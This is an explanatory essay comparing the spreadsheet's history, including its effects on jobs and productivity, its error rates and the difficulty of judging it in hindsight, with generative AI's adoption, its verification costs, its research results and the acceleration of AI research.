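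A bigger difficulty appeared after 2000, when the stock market crashed and companies sharply cut their spending on computers and telecommunications equipment. If that spending had produced the boom, productivity growth should have slowed. In his 2003 paper *Exploding Productivity Growth*, Gordon reported that it rose instead, from 2.56 percent a year between late 1995 and mid-2000 to 3.46 percent a year over the next three years. He asked whether economists had exaggerated the role of information technology. He thought they had neglected the delayed benefits of intangible investment, the severity of corporate cost-cutting and the movement of work to other countries.

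These explanations imply different futures. Delayed benefits would fit the productivity J-curve, with companies profiting from the training and reorganisation they had paid for in the 1990s. Companies that were getting more work out of fewer people would soon run out of ways to save. Economists could not tell the two apart from the figures for 2000 to 2003, because both raise output per hour while companies employ fewer people.

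### The slowdown that few people saw

By then even the sceptics had changed their minds. Robert Gordon had long doubted that computers would match the great inventions of the past, but he raised his estimate of trend growth from 1.85 percent in 1999 to 2.25 percent in 2000 and 2.5 percent in 2003, according to Edge and colleagues. The surveyed forecasters estimated 2.6 percent in early 2004, but productivity growth slowed soon afterwards.

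For about a year from mid-2005, the Kahn and Rich model moved closer to the right answer. It gave a higher probability of slow growth, though still well below one half, because pay was rising slowly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics then revised the pay figures upwards. In November 2006 Kahn and Rich called the episode a "false alarm" and reported that the probability of slow growth was below 5 percent. The model's estimate of trend growth was still close to 2.9 percent, and its ten-year forecast had hardly changed since 1999.

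Jorgenson, Ho and Stiroh were more cautious in *A Retrospective Look at the U.S. Productivity Growth Resurgence* (2008). They traced how economists had gone from thinking information technology was unimportant to treating it as a main cause of the boom, and noted that its contribution had shrunk since 2000. They projected that productivity would grow by about 2.4 percent a year over the next decade, only moderately below the average since 1995.

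Growth over that decade was about 1.4 percent a year, which raises output per hour by 15 percent in ten years, compared with 27 percent at the projected rate. Economists now date the slowdown to about 2004, before both forecasts. The financial crisis of 2008 later made it worse, though no productivity model could have been expected to foresee the crisis. The 1.4 percent rate was very close to the 1.3 percent that Kahn and Rich had estimated for their slow state, to which their model had given such a low probability.

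With about two years of data, the model would have detected the change in the 1990s. With about the same amount of data, it would not have detected the slowdown by late 2006, although the change was of similar size. This was partly because the statistics it relied on were revised in a direction that made the slowdown harder to detect. Two cases are too few to show how reliable the model is, but they give no reason to expect a clear answer within two years every time.

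Fast productivity growth lasted from about 1996 to 2004. Surveyed forecasters recognised it in early 2000, about halfway through, and then expected it to continue for at least another decade. The years of data that had established the speed-up were of very little help in predicting how long it would last.

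## What later research says about spreadsheets, and what hindsight cannot settle

Anyone can now check the predictions that forecasters made in the 1980s against official counts. The best record is a monthly survey in which the US government asks households what work their members do. According to IPUMS's *Occupation Codes*, the survey used the same list of occupations from 1983 to 1991. That makes 1983, four years after VisiCalc went on sale, the earliest convenient starting point.

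### Clerks, accountants and analysts

The table gives the number of people employed, in thousands. The 1983 and 1999 counts come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the 1995 counts from its *Employed persons by detailed occupation, sex, race, and Hispanic origin*. The 2025 counts are the labor force minus the unemployed, using figures from the Bureau's *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages*.

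| | 1983 | 1995 | 1999 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | 1,970 | 1,776 | 1,691 | 1,254 |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,105 | 1,526 | 1,658 | 1,766 |
| Financial managers | 357 | 605 | 753 | 1,432 |
| Financial and investment analysts | No separate count | No separate count | No separate count | 422 |
| Everyone in work | 100,834 | 124,900 | 133,488 | 163,493 |

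Between 1983 and 2025, the country lost 716,000 bookkeeping clerks and gained 661,000 accountants. Total employment grew by 62 percent over those years, so if clerks had kept their 1983 share of all jobs, there would have been about 3.2 million of them in 2025, two and a half times the actual number.

The same adjustment removes the whole gain for accountants. They made up 1.10 percent of American workers in 1983, 1.24 percent in 1999 and 1.08 percent in 2025. Their share rose while personal computers were spreading through offices, but later fell below its 1983 level.

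These tables can't show how many financial analyst jobs appeared after the spreadsheet. The older lists of occupations had no category for financial analysts, and the survey probably counted most of them as "other financial officers", a group of 717,000 people in 1995. Statisticians replaced the list again in 1992 and 2003, so even rows that look continuous may not cover exactly the same jobs throughout.

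### How the forecasts turned out

The official projections started from 1982 and counted jobs, while the survey counts people, so the comparison is rough.

| Forecast from the 1980s | What the survey recorded |
|---|---|
| Official projection to 1995: clerks up 24 to 29% | Up 12% from 1983 |
| Official projection to 1995: accountants up 38 to 44% | Up 38% |
| Official projection to 1995: managers up 26 to 31% | Up 60% |
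| Office of Technology Assessment: office jobs peak in the 1990s | 18.4 million clerical workers in both 1995 and 1999, and fewer since |
| Office of Technology Assessment: heavy losses in data entry | Up from 311,000 in 1983 to 746,000 in 1999, then down to 229,000 in 2025 |
| Hunt and Hunt: clerical jobs grow at or slightly below the average rate | Up 12% by 1995, against 24% for all workers |

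The Bureau's forecast for accountants was almost exactly right, although it assumed that no new technology would affect them. The same method failed to predict the slowdown in clerical work and the rapid growth in management.

The Office of Technology Assessment's prediction about data entry was badly wrong in 1999 but right by 2025. Because the forecast covered the years up to 2000, it counts as wrong, though the reasoning about which jobs computers would eventually replace was good. The office also expected companies to need fewer lower-level managers. The total number of managers grew, while the number of people supervising clerks stayed at about 675,000 from 1983 to 1999.

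Leontief and Duchin's best-known figures cannot be checked, because they compare the economy of 2000 with a hypothetical one that nobody can observe. But Leontief and Duchin also forecast that total employment would grow by 76 percent between 1978 and 2000, even with rapid automation. It grew by about 43 percent, so the Office of Technology Assessment was right to say that they expected too many new jobs.

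### Where the popular numbers come from

Most people who cite the spreadsheet in arguments about automation use a different pair of figures, 400,000 fewer clerks and 600,000 more accountants. The economist Tim Harford popularised them in the BBC's *How computing's first 'killer app' changed everything*, which measures the change from 1980. He also used them in a newspaper column quoted in Memex's *So is the spreadsheet an example of job-destroying automation?*, where they cover the 35 years after VisiCalc's launch. Both times he credited Planet Money, an American public radio programme.

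Planet Money's episode on spreadsheets (Kestenbaum and Goldstein, 2017) first ran in 2015. A short version from that year, *How The Electronic Spreadsheet Revolutionized Business* (Goldstein, 2015), makes the same claim without numbers. Harford gives no official series for the figures.

Both changes are in the right direction, but their size depends on choices that the popular version leaves out. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks*, there were 1,532,400 such jobs in 2025, far more than the household survey's figure, partly because one person can hold two jobs. Subtracting this jobs figure from the 1983 household survey count gives a loss of 438,000 clerks, while using the household survey for both counts gives a loss of 716,000.

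The measured change in employment also depends on the final year. UCLA Anderson Review's *Technology's Hidden Role in the Accountant Shortage* cites an analysis in which the United States had lost 340,000 accountants in five years and had 1.6 million left. The gain since 1983 was more than 800,000 at the start of those five years and about 500,000 at the end. The number of full-time bookkeeping clerks also fell, from 1,112,000 in 2000 to 657,000 in 2019, but then rose to 890,000 in 2025, according to FRED's *Employed full time*, a series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. Some of that movement is survey noise, since the number rose 14 percent in the last year alone.

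### How often spreadsheets are wrong

In 1984, Kapor and Levy worried about hidden mistakes in spreadsheets but had only anecdotes as evidence. Three years later, IBM researchers Polly Brown and John Gould asked nine experienced users to build three spreadsheets each. The users were confident in their work, but 44 percent of the spreadsheets contained errors. A researcher could have run this experiment in 1980, without the benefit of hindsight.

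Audits of companies' working spreadsheets took longer because auditors needed access to them and a reliable way to check every formula. Raymond Panko of the University of Hawaii collected these studies in *What We Know About Spreadsheet Errors*, first published in 1998 and revised in 2008. In the more careful audits, roughly nine in ten spreadsheets had at least one error.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because a large spreadsheet has many formulas that could be wrong. Suppose a careful person gets 1 percent of formulas wrong. The chance that a spreadsheet with 100 formulas has no error is 0.99 to the 100th power, or about 37 percent. With 500 formulas, it is less than 1 percent. Panko argued that people who build spreadsheets make mistakes about as often as people who write computer programs. Programmers expect these mistakes and spend much of their time testing, while most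 spreadsheet users test very little.

An error may also make no difference to the result. Stephen Powell, Kenneth Baker and Barry Lawson of Dartmouth College found mistakes in about 1 to 2 percent of formulas in 50 working spreadsheets. In 2009 they measured the effects of errors in 25 more. Many of the errors did not change any number, and many others affected only unimportant parts of the sheet, but a few changed key results substantially. These audits did not compare spreadsheets with the same work done on paper, so we cannot tell from them whether business figures became more or less accurate after 1979.

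The best-known spreadsheet error is in *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), by the Harvard economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff. They reported that when a rich country's public debt exceeded 90 percent of its annual output, its economy shrank by an average of 0.1 percent a year. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the paper to support spending cuts. In 2013 Thomas Herndon, a graduate student, obtained the spreadsheet and saw that the formula for the average stopped five rows too early, leaving out five of the 20 countries. He and his colleagues Michael Ash and Robert Pollin recalculated the average as growth of 2.2 percent a year.

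The missing rows explain only 0.3 points of that difference. Most of the rest came from years absent from the data and from the way Reinhart and Rogoff averaged countries, which gave a single bad year in New Zealand the same weight as 19 years in Britain. They accepted the spreadsheet error and defended their other choices. Governments might well have cut spending without the paper, so nobody can say how much harm the mistake did.

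England's lost Covid-19 cases are better evidence of harm. In autumn 2020, Public Health England was collecting test results in an old Excel file format that holds at most 65,536 rows. Each case took up several rows, so a file was full after about 1,400 cases, and the system dropped the rest. Nearly 16,000 cases went missing between September 25 and October 2. Willison's *The Tyranny of Spreadsheets* traces the loss to the row limit. The people who tested positive had received their results, but contact tracers did not know about the cases and so did not warn those people's contacts.

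The number of missing cases varied from area to area for reasons that had little to do with how fast the virus was already spreading, so the economists Thiemo Fetzer and Thomas Graeber could compare areas missing many cases with similar areas missing few. Within months they estimated that the failure had led to more than 125,000 extra infections and more than 1,500 extra deaths. A newer Excel format, with room for about a million rows, would have prevented the failure.

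Organisations can avoid many such mistakes by limiting what they use spreadsheets for. In *Snobby About Excel*, DeLong introduces an essay by Dan Davies about an old professional rule. People could experiment in Excel for their own purposes, but before anyone else relied on the work, somebody had to rebuild it, check it and take responsibility for it.

### The spreadsheet or the personal computer?

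No published study appears to separate the spreadsheet's effect on jobs or productivity from that of the personal computer. The popular job figures are simply the difference between two years' counts, so they also reflect everything else that changed in between, including accounting packages, payroll software, the internet and the movement of office work to other countries. The Bureau expects the number of bookkeeping jobs to fall by another 6 percent by 2035 and attributes this to software in general.

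The effects of spreadsheets are hard to separate from those of computers because people adopted them together. Many bought a computer to run VisiCalc. To separate the effects, a researcher would need a group of offices that had computers but no spreadsheets and were otherwise like offices that had both. In 1989, the survey behind Krueger's work on pay included a question about spreadsheet use, but spreadsheet users differed from other workers in all the ways that had made using a pencil appear to raise pay.

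Even a perfect survey would not show what would have happened without VisiCalc. People might have gone on using paper, bought a different spreadsheet a year later, or never bought a personal computer at all, and the spreadsheet's effect depends on which of these we compare with what did happen.

### Fogel's railroads

The economic historian Robert Fogel had faced this difficulty with a larger technology. Historians often described railroads as indispensable to American growth. In *Railroads and American Economic Growth* (1964), he asked what the country would have lost in 1890 if it had used the next best alternative, which was mainly boats and wagons:

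*social saving = cost of moving the same goods by the alternative − cost of moving them by rail*

Fogel first estimated that railroads saved minus $38 million on farm products shipped between regions, because freight rates were lower by boat than by train. He then added the costs that freight rates leave out. Boats lost more cargo, and workers had to load goods more often and haul them to the water by wagon. Merchants also needed larger stocks because boats were slow and canals froze in winter. With these costs included, the estimated saving was $73 million, about 0.6 percent of national output. Adding shorter journeys brought the total for farm products to less than 3 percent of output.

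He also asked what people would have built without railroads. About 5,000 miles of extra canals would have brought nearly all the country's farmland within 40 miles of a waterway, and including them reduced the estimated loss further.

Critics, including Paul David, objected that Fogel had left out how cheap transport allowed other industries to grow and become more efficient. Later researchers tried to include some of these effects. In *Growth Off the Rails* (2024), Richard Hornbeck and Martin Rotemberg estimated that American productivity in 1890 would have been roughly a quarter lower without railroads. Their estimate and Fogel's measure somewhat different things, but economists were still disagreeing about the size of the effect more than 130 years later, despite having excellent records of what the railroads carried.

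The same method works for spreadsheets in principle. In an example with invented numbers, people in a country with an annual output of $1 trillion revise 200 million financial tables a year on spreadsheets, at a cost of $5 each in time and equipment.

| Assumed alternative | Cost of each revision | Annual saving from spreadsheets | Share of national output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, with just as many revisions | $100 | $19 billion | 1.9% |
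| Paper, with only 10 million revisions | $100 | $10 billion | 1.0% |
| Planning software on a mainframe | $15 | $2 billion | 0.2% |
| A slightly worse spreadsheet from another company | $5.50 | $0.1 billion | 0.01% |

The largest estimate is 190 times the smallest, although the number of revisions and the cost of doing them on a spreadsheet never change.

The first row uses Fogel's assumption that people would have done the same amount of work without the technology. That assumption suits spreadsheets poorly, because few people would pay $100 for every what-if question they now ask for $5. In the second row, people give up 190 million of the revisions. If the values of those revisions are spread evenly between $5 and $100, people lose an average of $47.50 on each, or about $9 billion in total. They also pay $95 more for each of the 10 million revisions they still make, which adds nearly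 $1 billion.

The last row is the best choice for judging VisiCalc itself. Strong competitors appeared within a few years of its launch, so without it someone else would probably have made a similar program soon. Paper is a better comparison for judging electronic spreadsheets in general. Judging what personal computers did for office work means removing the computer from the comparison as well, and the saving is then no longer due to the spreadsheet alone.

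Fogel's method also leaves out work that nobody would have started without the technology. Harford argues that spreadsheets created new kinds of jobs in finance. If he is right, the effect of spreadsheets is larger than any saving on existing work, but measuring it means guessing what the people in those jobs would otherwise have done.

### Descriptions that come later

Historians can also say true things about an event that nobody could have known when it happened. Arthur Danto explained why in *Analytical Philosophy of History* (1965) by imagining an Ideal Chronicler who knows and records everything as it happens, including people's thoughts. In 1618 the Chronicler could record every detail of the revolt in Bohemia but could not write that the Thirty Years' War had begun, because that description also refers to what happened over the next three decades.

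Danto called such statements narrative sentences. They describe one event by connecting it to a later one, so better evidence at the time would not have been enough to establish them. The Chronicler could have written on October 17, 1979 that VisiCalc had gone on sale. The BBC could describe it as probably the first "killer app", a program so useful that people buy a computer just to run it, only after people had done so and other programs had followed.

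Danto's argument applies only to descriptions that depend on later events. It was already true in 1984 that Don Jackson had made a saving on his client's billing plan. Danto also gives no reason to expect a final verdict, since later events keep changing which descriptions are true. In 1999 a historian could have called VisiCalc the start of a lasting rise in accountants' share of employment, but by 2025 that description was false.

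People at the time might still be able to guess which events will matter. Joseph Risi and colleagues tested this in *Predicting History* (2019), using nearly two million cables that American diplomats sent between 1973 and 1979. They measured how important each cable seemed at the time by how officials handled it, for example how urgent or secret they marked it. They measured its historical importance by whether government historians, decades later, included it among the very few cables they chose for the official record of American foreign policy.

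Cables that had seemed important were more likely to enter the record, but the great majority of them did not. A computer model that also used the cables' text did better and could help archivists decide what to read first, but it still made many mistakes.

Historic events are hard to identify partly because they are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one cable in 1,000 is historic, and that a very good test flags 80 percent of the historic cables and only 5 percent of the others. Among a million cables, it flags 800 historic ones and about 50,000 ordinary ones, so more than 98 percent of the cables it flags are ordinary.

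The study supports Danto's view that contemporaries are poor judges of what will be historic, but it is weaker evidence about technology. The historians could include only a few cables, and other historians might have chosen differently. An economist judging spreadsheets in 1984 also had far fewer candidates than a diplomat reading thousands of cables, and could watch sales grow for several years before deciding.

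### Remembering what we expected

Knowing the outcome also makes it harder to judge people who didn't know it. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave volunteers a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, with four possible endings. He didn't tell some volunteers how the war had ended, and told the others that one of the four endings had happened, varying which one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been.

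Volunteers who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34 percent chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57 percent. In another experiment, Fischhoff told people the outcome but asked them to answer as if they did not know it. They still rated that outcome as more likely than people who had never been told did.

Fischhoff also worked with Ruth Beyth to test people's memories of their own forecasts. Before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked students how likely various outcomes were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. After the trips, they asked the students to recall their answers. When students believed something had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher chance than they really had.

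Later recollections of the spreadsheet's early years are weak evidence of what people expected then, and records from the time are much better. Harford writes that VisiCalc was a sensation "almost overnight", but five years after its launch, fewer than one in ten American workplaces had a personal computer.

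## Since 2022: where AI resembles the spreadsheet and where it differs

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and within fifteen months people were comparing it with VisiCalc. In mid-February 2024, ArnoldIT's blog post *Is AI Another VisiCalc Moment?* responded to a Financial Times essay by Tim Harford on what the birth of the spreadsheet could teach people about generative AI. Harford had also popularised the figures on clerk jobs lost and accountant jobs gained.

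### The comparison as its advocates make it

Harford's argument depends on the difference between a task and a job. In the column that Memex quotes, he writes that the spreadsheet ended the task of filling in and correcting paper ledgers, but accountancy then became cheaper and more powerful, "so people demanded more of it". In his essay on generative AI, which Office Watch's *Spreadsheets are a warning about the future of AI* summarises, he credits the spreadsheet with automating tedious work and empowering workers, but also warns that people who don't understand such a tool can misuse it. ArnoldIT took Harford's main message to be that AI would probably create jobs.

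Benedict Evans, an independent technology analyst, told a conference in March 2026 that the number of accountants grew by 60 percent in the decade after spreadsheets appeared, because their job involved judgement and experience as well as sums. He contrasted them with elevator operators, who had nothing left to do once elevators became automatic. Semafor's *Workers need to figure out their ‘real’ job in AI age* (2026) attributes the accountancy figure to census data. The household survey recorded a smaller rise, 38 percent between 1983 and 1995. The contrast between the two jobs is also much easier to draw afterwards, since in 1979 nobody knew how much work clients would still pay accountants to do once a machine did the arithmetic.

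Evans pointed out in his 2024 essay *Looking for AI use-cases* that the spreadsheet's success was narrow at first. Accountants who saw VisiCalc were eager to buy it, even though an Apple II that could run it cost about $12,000 in 2024 dollars. A lawyer might have admired the program but had no use for it. Lawyers needed word processors and designers needed design software, and somebody had to think of, build and sell those products. A language model can attempt all these kinds of work without new software for each. But Evans thought that people would still have to notice, one task at a time, what they could use it for.

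He was more definite two years later. By then most big companies had given all their staff a chatbot. A few people used it a great deal, more used it a couple of times a week, and many hardly used it at all. In *AI, tools and transformation*, Evans argues that the result would have been much the same if a company had given everyone a PC and Lotus 1-2-3 in 1983. The spreadsheets would have been useful but would not have made the company's invoice processing efficient. He distinguishes improvised work, which people do in spreadsheets and email, from work a company has organised around dedicated software with security, audits and someone in charge. Tasks move from the first kind to the second when they become frequent and money depends on them. His example is Carta, a $4 billion company that, as he puts it, manages one spreadsheet for a chief financial officer.

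Dan Davies, whose essay DeLong introduces, had been more sceptical about AI. In February 2026 he decided that coding tools such as Anthropic's Claude Code, which write software from a description in ordinary language, might be the "killer app" he had been looking for, because people were spending money on them and making their own programs. He also expected an old problem with spreadsheets to return. Office workers build their own because that is quicker than arranging a meeting with IT, and a bank can end up tracking large risks in a file on someone's desktop. A big enough spreadsheet becomes unmanageable and its owner has to ask for help, but a "super-Excel" might let people go much further first. Davies left open whether AI could clear up the resulting mess at a reasonable cost.

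Together these writers describe a cheap tool that spreads through its users, takes over routine work, changes what jobs involve and makes some mistakes easier to make. AI fits some parts of that description better than others.

### Adoption has been fast but shallow

The best comparison of adoption speeds comes from the economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming, who have surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64 since 2024. The Harvard Gazette (2024) published their early figures alongside those for older technologies. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) gives the latest figure.

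| | Time since launch | Share of people using it |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | 3 years | 20% |
| Internet | 2 years | 20% |
| Generative AI, August 2024 | Under 2 years | Nearly 40% |
| Generative AI, May 2026 | 3.5 years | 62% |

The choice of start date matters a good deal. Bick, Blandin and Deming start from each technology's first mass-market product, which for computers was the 1981 IBM PC. Starting from the 1977 Apple II would make computer adoption look four years slower.

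Generative AI's spread at work is closer to the personal computer's. An early version of *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* concluded that work use had spread "as fast as" the personal computer, while the 2026 journal version concluded that it had spread faster. Both versions describe late 2024, but the first found that 23 percent of employed people had used generative AI for work in the previous week, and the second found 27 percent.

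Since then AI's lead in adoption has grown. In Krueger's data, 47 percent of American workers used a computer in 1993, twelve years after IBM's PC. According to the Stanford lab, work use of generative AI is approaching 50 percent after three and a half years in two surveys, but has recently declined in a third.

AI is a smaller part of people's work than these figures suggest. Nearly 90 percent of users use it every week, but only about a quarter use it every day. In late 2024, workers used it during between 1 and 7 percent of all working hours. Trying a chatbot also costs almost nothing, because most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. Someone who spent $3,000 on a computer in 1980 had to expect a substantial benefit, so each early VisiCalc sale is better evidence of usefulness than each new chatbot user.

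In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) asked workers for their occupation, showed them its ten most important tasks, and asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. In four surveys between August 2025 and May 2026, four out of five occupations had adoption rates above 20 percent, but only one in six had a rate above 70 percent. No single task reached 70 percent. Even people doing almost the same work often differed in whether they used AI.

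That pattern supports Evans's view that people who are given a tool don't necessarily know what to do with it. Bick and colleagues also found that people who used AI for one task tended to start using it for others. They suggest that workers need to make the effort to learn AI only once and can then apply what they learned to other tasks. If so, workers should use AI more extensively as they gain experience, even if the models stop improving.

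Adoption has also differed from what researchers expected. AI exposure scores, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI could do, explained 5 to 53 percent of the variation in adoption across occupations, depending on which score was used. Clerical workers in particular used AI less than their scores implied, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. The Office of Technology Assessment had likewise expected computers to replace data-entry clerks sooner than they did.

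### Checking a formula and checking a draft

A spreadsheet formula always gives the same answer for the same numbers. Someone who has checked it carefully can reuse it next month and check only the new inputs. A language model may word the same report differently each time and may invent a fact, so the user has to check every new draft.

Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, builds his case on this difference. Computers mostly sped up calculation and access to information, he argues, and a page found online was the same as the page on a library shelf. A spreadsheet could spread a bad input through a whole budget, "but it did not invent arithmetic". AI produces the finished text or code, and it can be wrong in ways that look right. Frey calls the cost of dealing with this the verification tax:

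*net gain = time saved producing the draft − time spent making sure it is right*

His example became public in April 2026. Sullivan & Cromwell, a leading Wall Street law firm, had filed an emergency motion containing fabricated citations in a Manhattan bankruptcy court. The opposing lawyers caught the fabrications, which the firm's own review had missed.

In an invented example of the tax, an analyst produces a similar report every month and can write it by hand, build a spreadsheet for it or ask a model for a draft. The figures are in hours.

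| | By hand | Spreadsheet | AI draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building it, once | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Checking the formulas, once | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Producing each report | 4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Checking each report | 1 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Total, first year | 60 | 24 | 25.2 |
| Total, second year | 60 | 9 | 25.2 |

In the first year, the spreadsheet and the AI draft save about the same amount of time. In the second year, the spreadsheet saves far more, because the analyst has already done most of the checking. A model that wrote its drafts instantly would save only another 1.2 hours a year, while halving the checking time would save 12. This is why Frey calls checking a bottleneck and expects the largest gains where mistakes do little harm and are easy to spot. He finds support in two workplace experiments, one where AI helped customer-support staff and one where it slowed down experienced programmers.

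Frey also warns that if firms let AI write first drafts and hire fewer junior lawyers, they will eventually run short of people who can find the mistakes, because checking a legal draft takes someone who could have written it.

The best reply to Frey is that spreadsheets needed verification too. Professionals were supposed to rebuild and check a spreadsheet before others relied on it. Many people skipped this step, which is partly why checking didn't become a bottleneck and why auditors later found so many errors. Frey is still right that AI's mistakes are different. A wrong formula stays in its cell until someone finds it, while a model can make a new mistake on something it got right the day before.

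People also checked one another's work long before AI. In the example, the handwritten report already needed an hour of checking, so AI adds one hour of checking, not two.

More importantly, AI can build tools that people need to check only once. Suppose the analyst has a model build the spreadsheet in one hour instead of ten, then spends the usual five hours checking the formulas. The first-year total falls from 24 hours to 15. Davies's friends were using Claude Code in much this way, to make tools and not just documents. His worry about office-built software applies here, because an analyst who can build a tool in an hour may be tempted to skip the five hours of checking.

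Frey's history is less convincing than his account of checking. He calls the gains from computers "relatively straightforward", yet companies bought computers for two decades before national productivity growth picked up, because they had to reorganise the work first. Frey also doesn't estimate how much of the economy's work is hard to check or how quickly checking will get cheaper, and he would need both estimates to show that AI will do less for growth than computers did. He says the main things that would help are records of where each claim came from and clear rules about who must verify what. He expects such changes to take much longer than the release of a new model. One federal judge in Texas already requires lawyers to certify that they have checked any AI-drafted language by traditional research.

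### Models change before the studies come out

Spreadsheets changed slowly. Programs became faster and gained graphs and larger sheets, but users still typed formulas into cells and made mistakes in them, so IBM's 1987 experiment on spreadsheet errors was useful evidence two decades later.

Studies of AI go out of date much sooner. Bick, Blandin and Deming's journal article appeared in 2026 with data from late 2024, when 45 percent of adults under 65 used generative AI. By May 2026 the figure was 62 percent. The experiment with programmers that Frey cited in May 2026 tested tools from early 2025. Its finding that programmers lost time may be correct for those tools, but it cannot show whether programmers still lose time with current ones.

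Testing the models directly is quicker, but it has become difficult too. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. One common reason is that the tests become too easy. If one model solves 40 out of 100 problems and the next solves 70, the improvement is clear, but once a model solves 98, the test can barely measure further improvement.

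Facts about how people use AI may stay true longer than facts about what the models can do. Bick and colleagues found that the ranking of tasks by AI use stayed stable across the four surveys from August 2025 to May 2026, although several new models came out in those months. So a study of which workers adopt AI, or of how a company reorganises around it, could still be informative after the models it covers are obsolete.

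### Research results that people can check at once

The largest difference between AI and the spreadsheet is that AI now does original research. VisiCalc helped people work out the consequences of their own assumptions, but it never proved a theorem. When AI produces results in mathematics and theoretical computer science, other people can confirm them within days.

In October 2026 AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a well-known conjecture about how hard certain problems are for computers. It concerns 3-SAT, a puzzle that asks whether a list of conditions can all be satisfied by making each variable true or false. Every condition has three alternatives, such as "A is true, or B is true, or C is false".

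The obvious method is to try every combination. With *n* variables there are 2ⁿ of them, so 30 variables give about a billion combinations and 60 give about a billion billion. Researchers had found cleverer methods, but in the worst case the time still grew exponentially. The hypothesis held that it always would:

*worst-case time ≥ 2^(c × n), for some fixed c greater than zero*

*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) briefly explains the conjecture and its disproof. OpenAI announced on October 26 that an internal system had disproved it, as Popular AI (2026) reported the next day in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) followed within hours of the announcement, with a proof that an internal Claude model had discovered. In both proofs the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so it becomes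 an ever smaller fraction of *n* as the puzzle gets larger, which rules out any fixed *c*. Anthropic's algorithm also counts how many combinations satisfy the list, which is a harder problem.

Both companies wrote their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer program checks every logical step, so people only have to confirm that the theorem in the Lean file is the one they care about. Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, had made this check for OpenAI's proof by October 27. He found that the Lean statement was correct for a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the hypothesis. By contrast, the mistake in Krueger's work on computers and pay went undiscovered for six years.

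Szeider also calculated, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, when the new algorithm becomes better than trying every combination. The best version in OpenAI's paper does so only on puzzles with at least 2 to the power 131,071 variables or conditions. That number has more than 39,000 digits, while the number of atoms in the observable universe has about 80. On any puzzle that fits into a computer's memory, the algorithm tries every combination. The discovery still matters to theorists, because they had proved many problems hard on the assumption that the hypothesis was true. It has no immediate commercial value, though someone may yet build a practical method on it.

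The refutation is excellent evidence that AI can do research at the highest level, but it is not evidence about productivity. By contrast, any competent accountant could have done the calculation for Don Jackson's billing plan in 1984, but using a spreadsheet saved hours that were worth money that day.

### More proofs than people can read

Research also has a version of Frey's bottleneck. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading conference in theoretical computer science, received about 800 papers in each of the two years before its 2027 edition. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* describes how AI has created a problem for its organisers by letting people produce papers that solve important open problems without understanding those problems or why anyone cares about them. Submissions to other conferences had already grown sharply. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference,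 received 12,000 for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

The organisers responded with experimental rules. Each author may submit at most five papers, and the call for papers requires every listed author to be human. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names. Authors may use AI, but they must disclose any substantial use and record a 20- to 30-minute talk about the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow reviewers to reject a paper for a poor talk alone.

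The committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, and STOC's public list shows 1,665. If three of the committee's 99 members read each paper, each member would have about 50 papers to read, compared with 24 at the old volume. Outside reviewers share the load, and the count does not show how many of the extra papers exist because of AI, but the organisers' concern is plausible. Anthropic's own refutation has a label on its host site that gives the extent of human understanding as "some parts".

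Lean can verify a proof in minutes or hours, but experts still have to spend time judging whether the theorem is interesting and what to work on next. AI has therefore moved the bottleneck in theoretical computer science from finding proofs to understanding them.

### How fast AI research is moving

AI companies also use their models to build better models. If this speeds up their research enough, the comparison with spreadsheets no longer holds, because spreadsheets never helped people design much better spreadsheets within months. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how far this had gone.

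METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many test scores. Since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

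METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the speedup. It also reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. Lorica (2026) stresses in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers and may be a poor guide to messier work.

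Outsiders cannot check the strongest evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic did not pay METR for the work, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration. Both facts are reasons to trust METR's judgement in making the estimate, but they do not replace the missing data.

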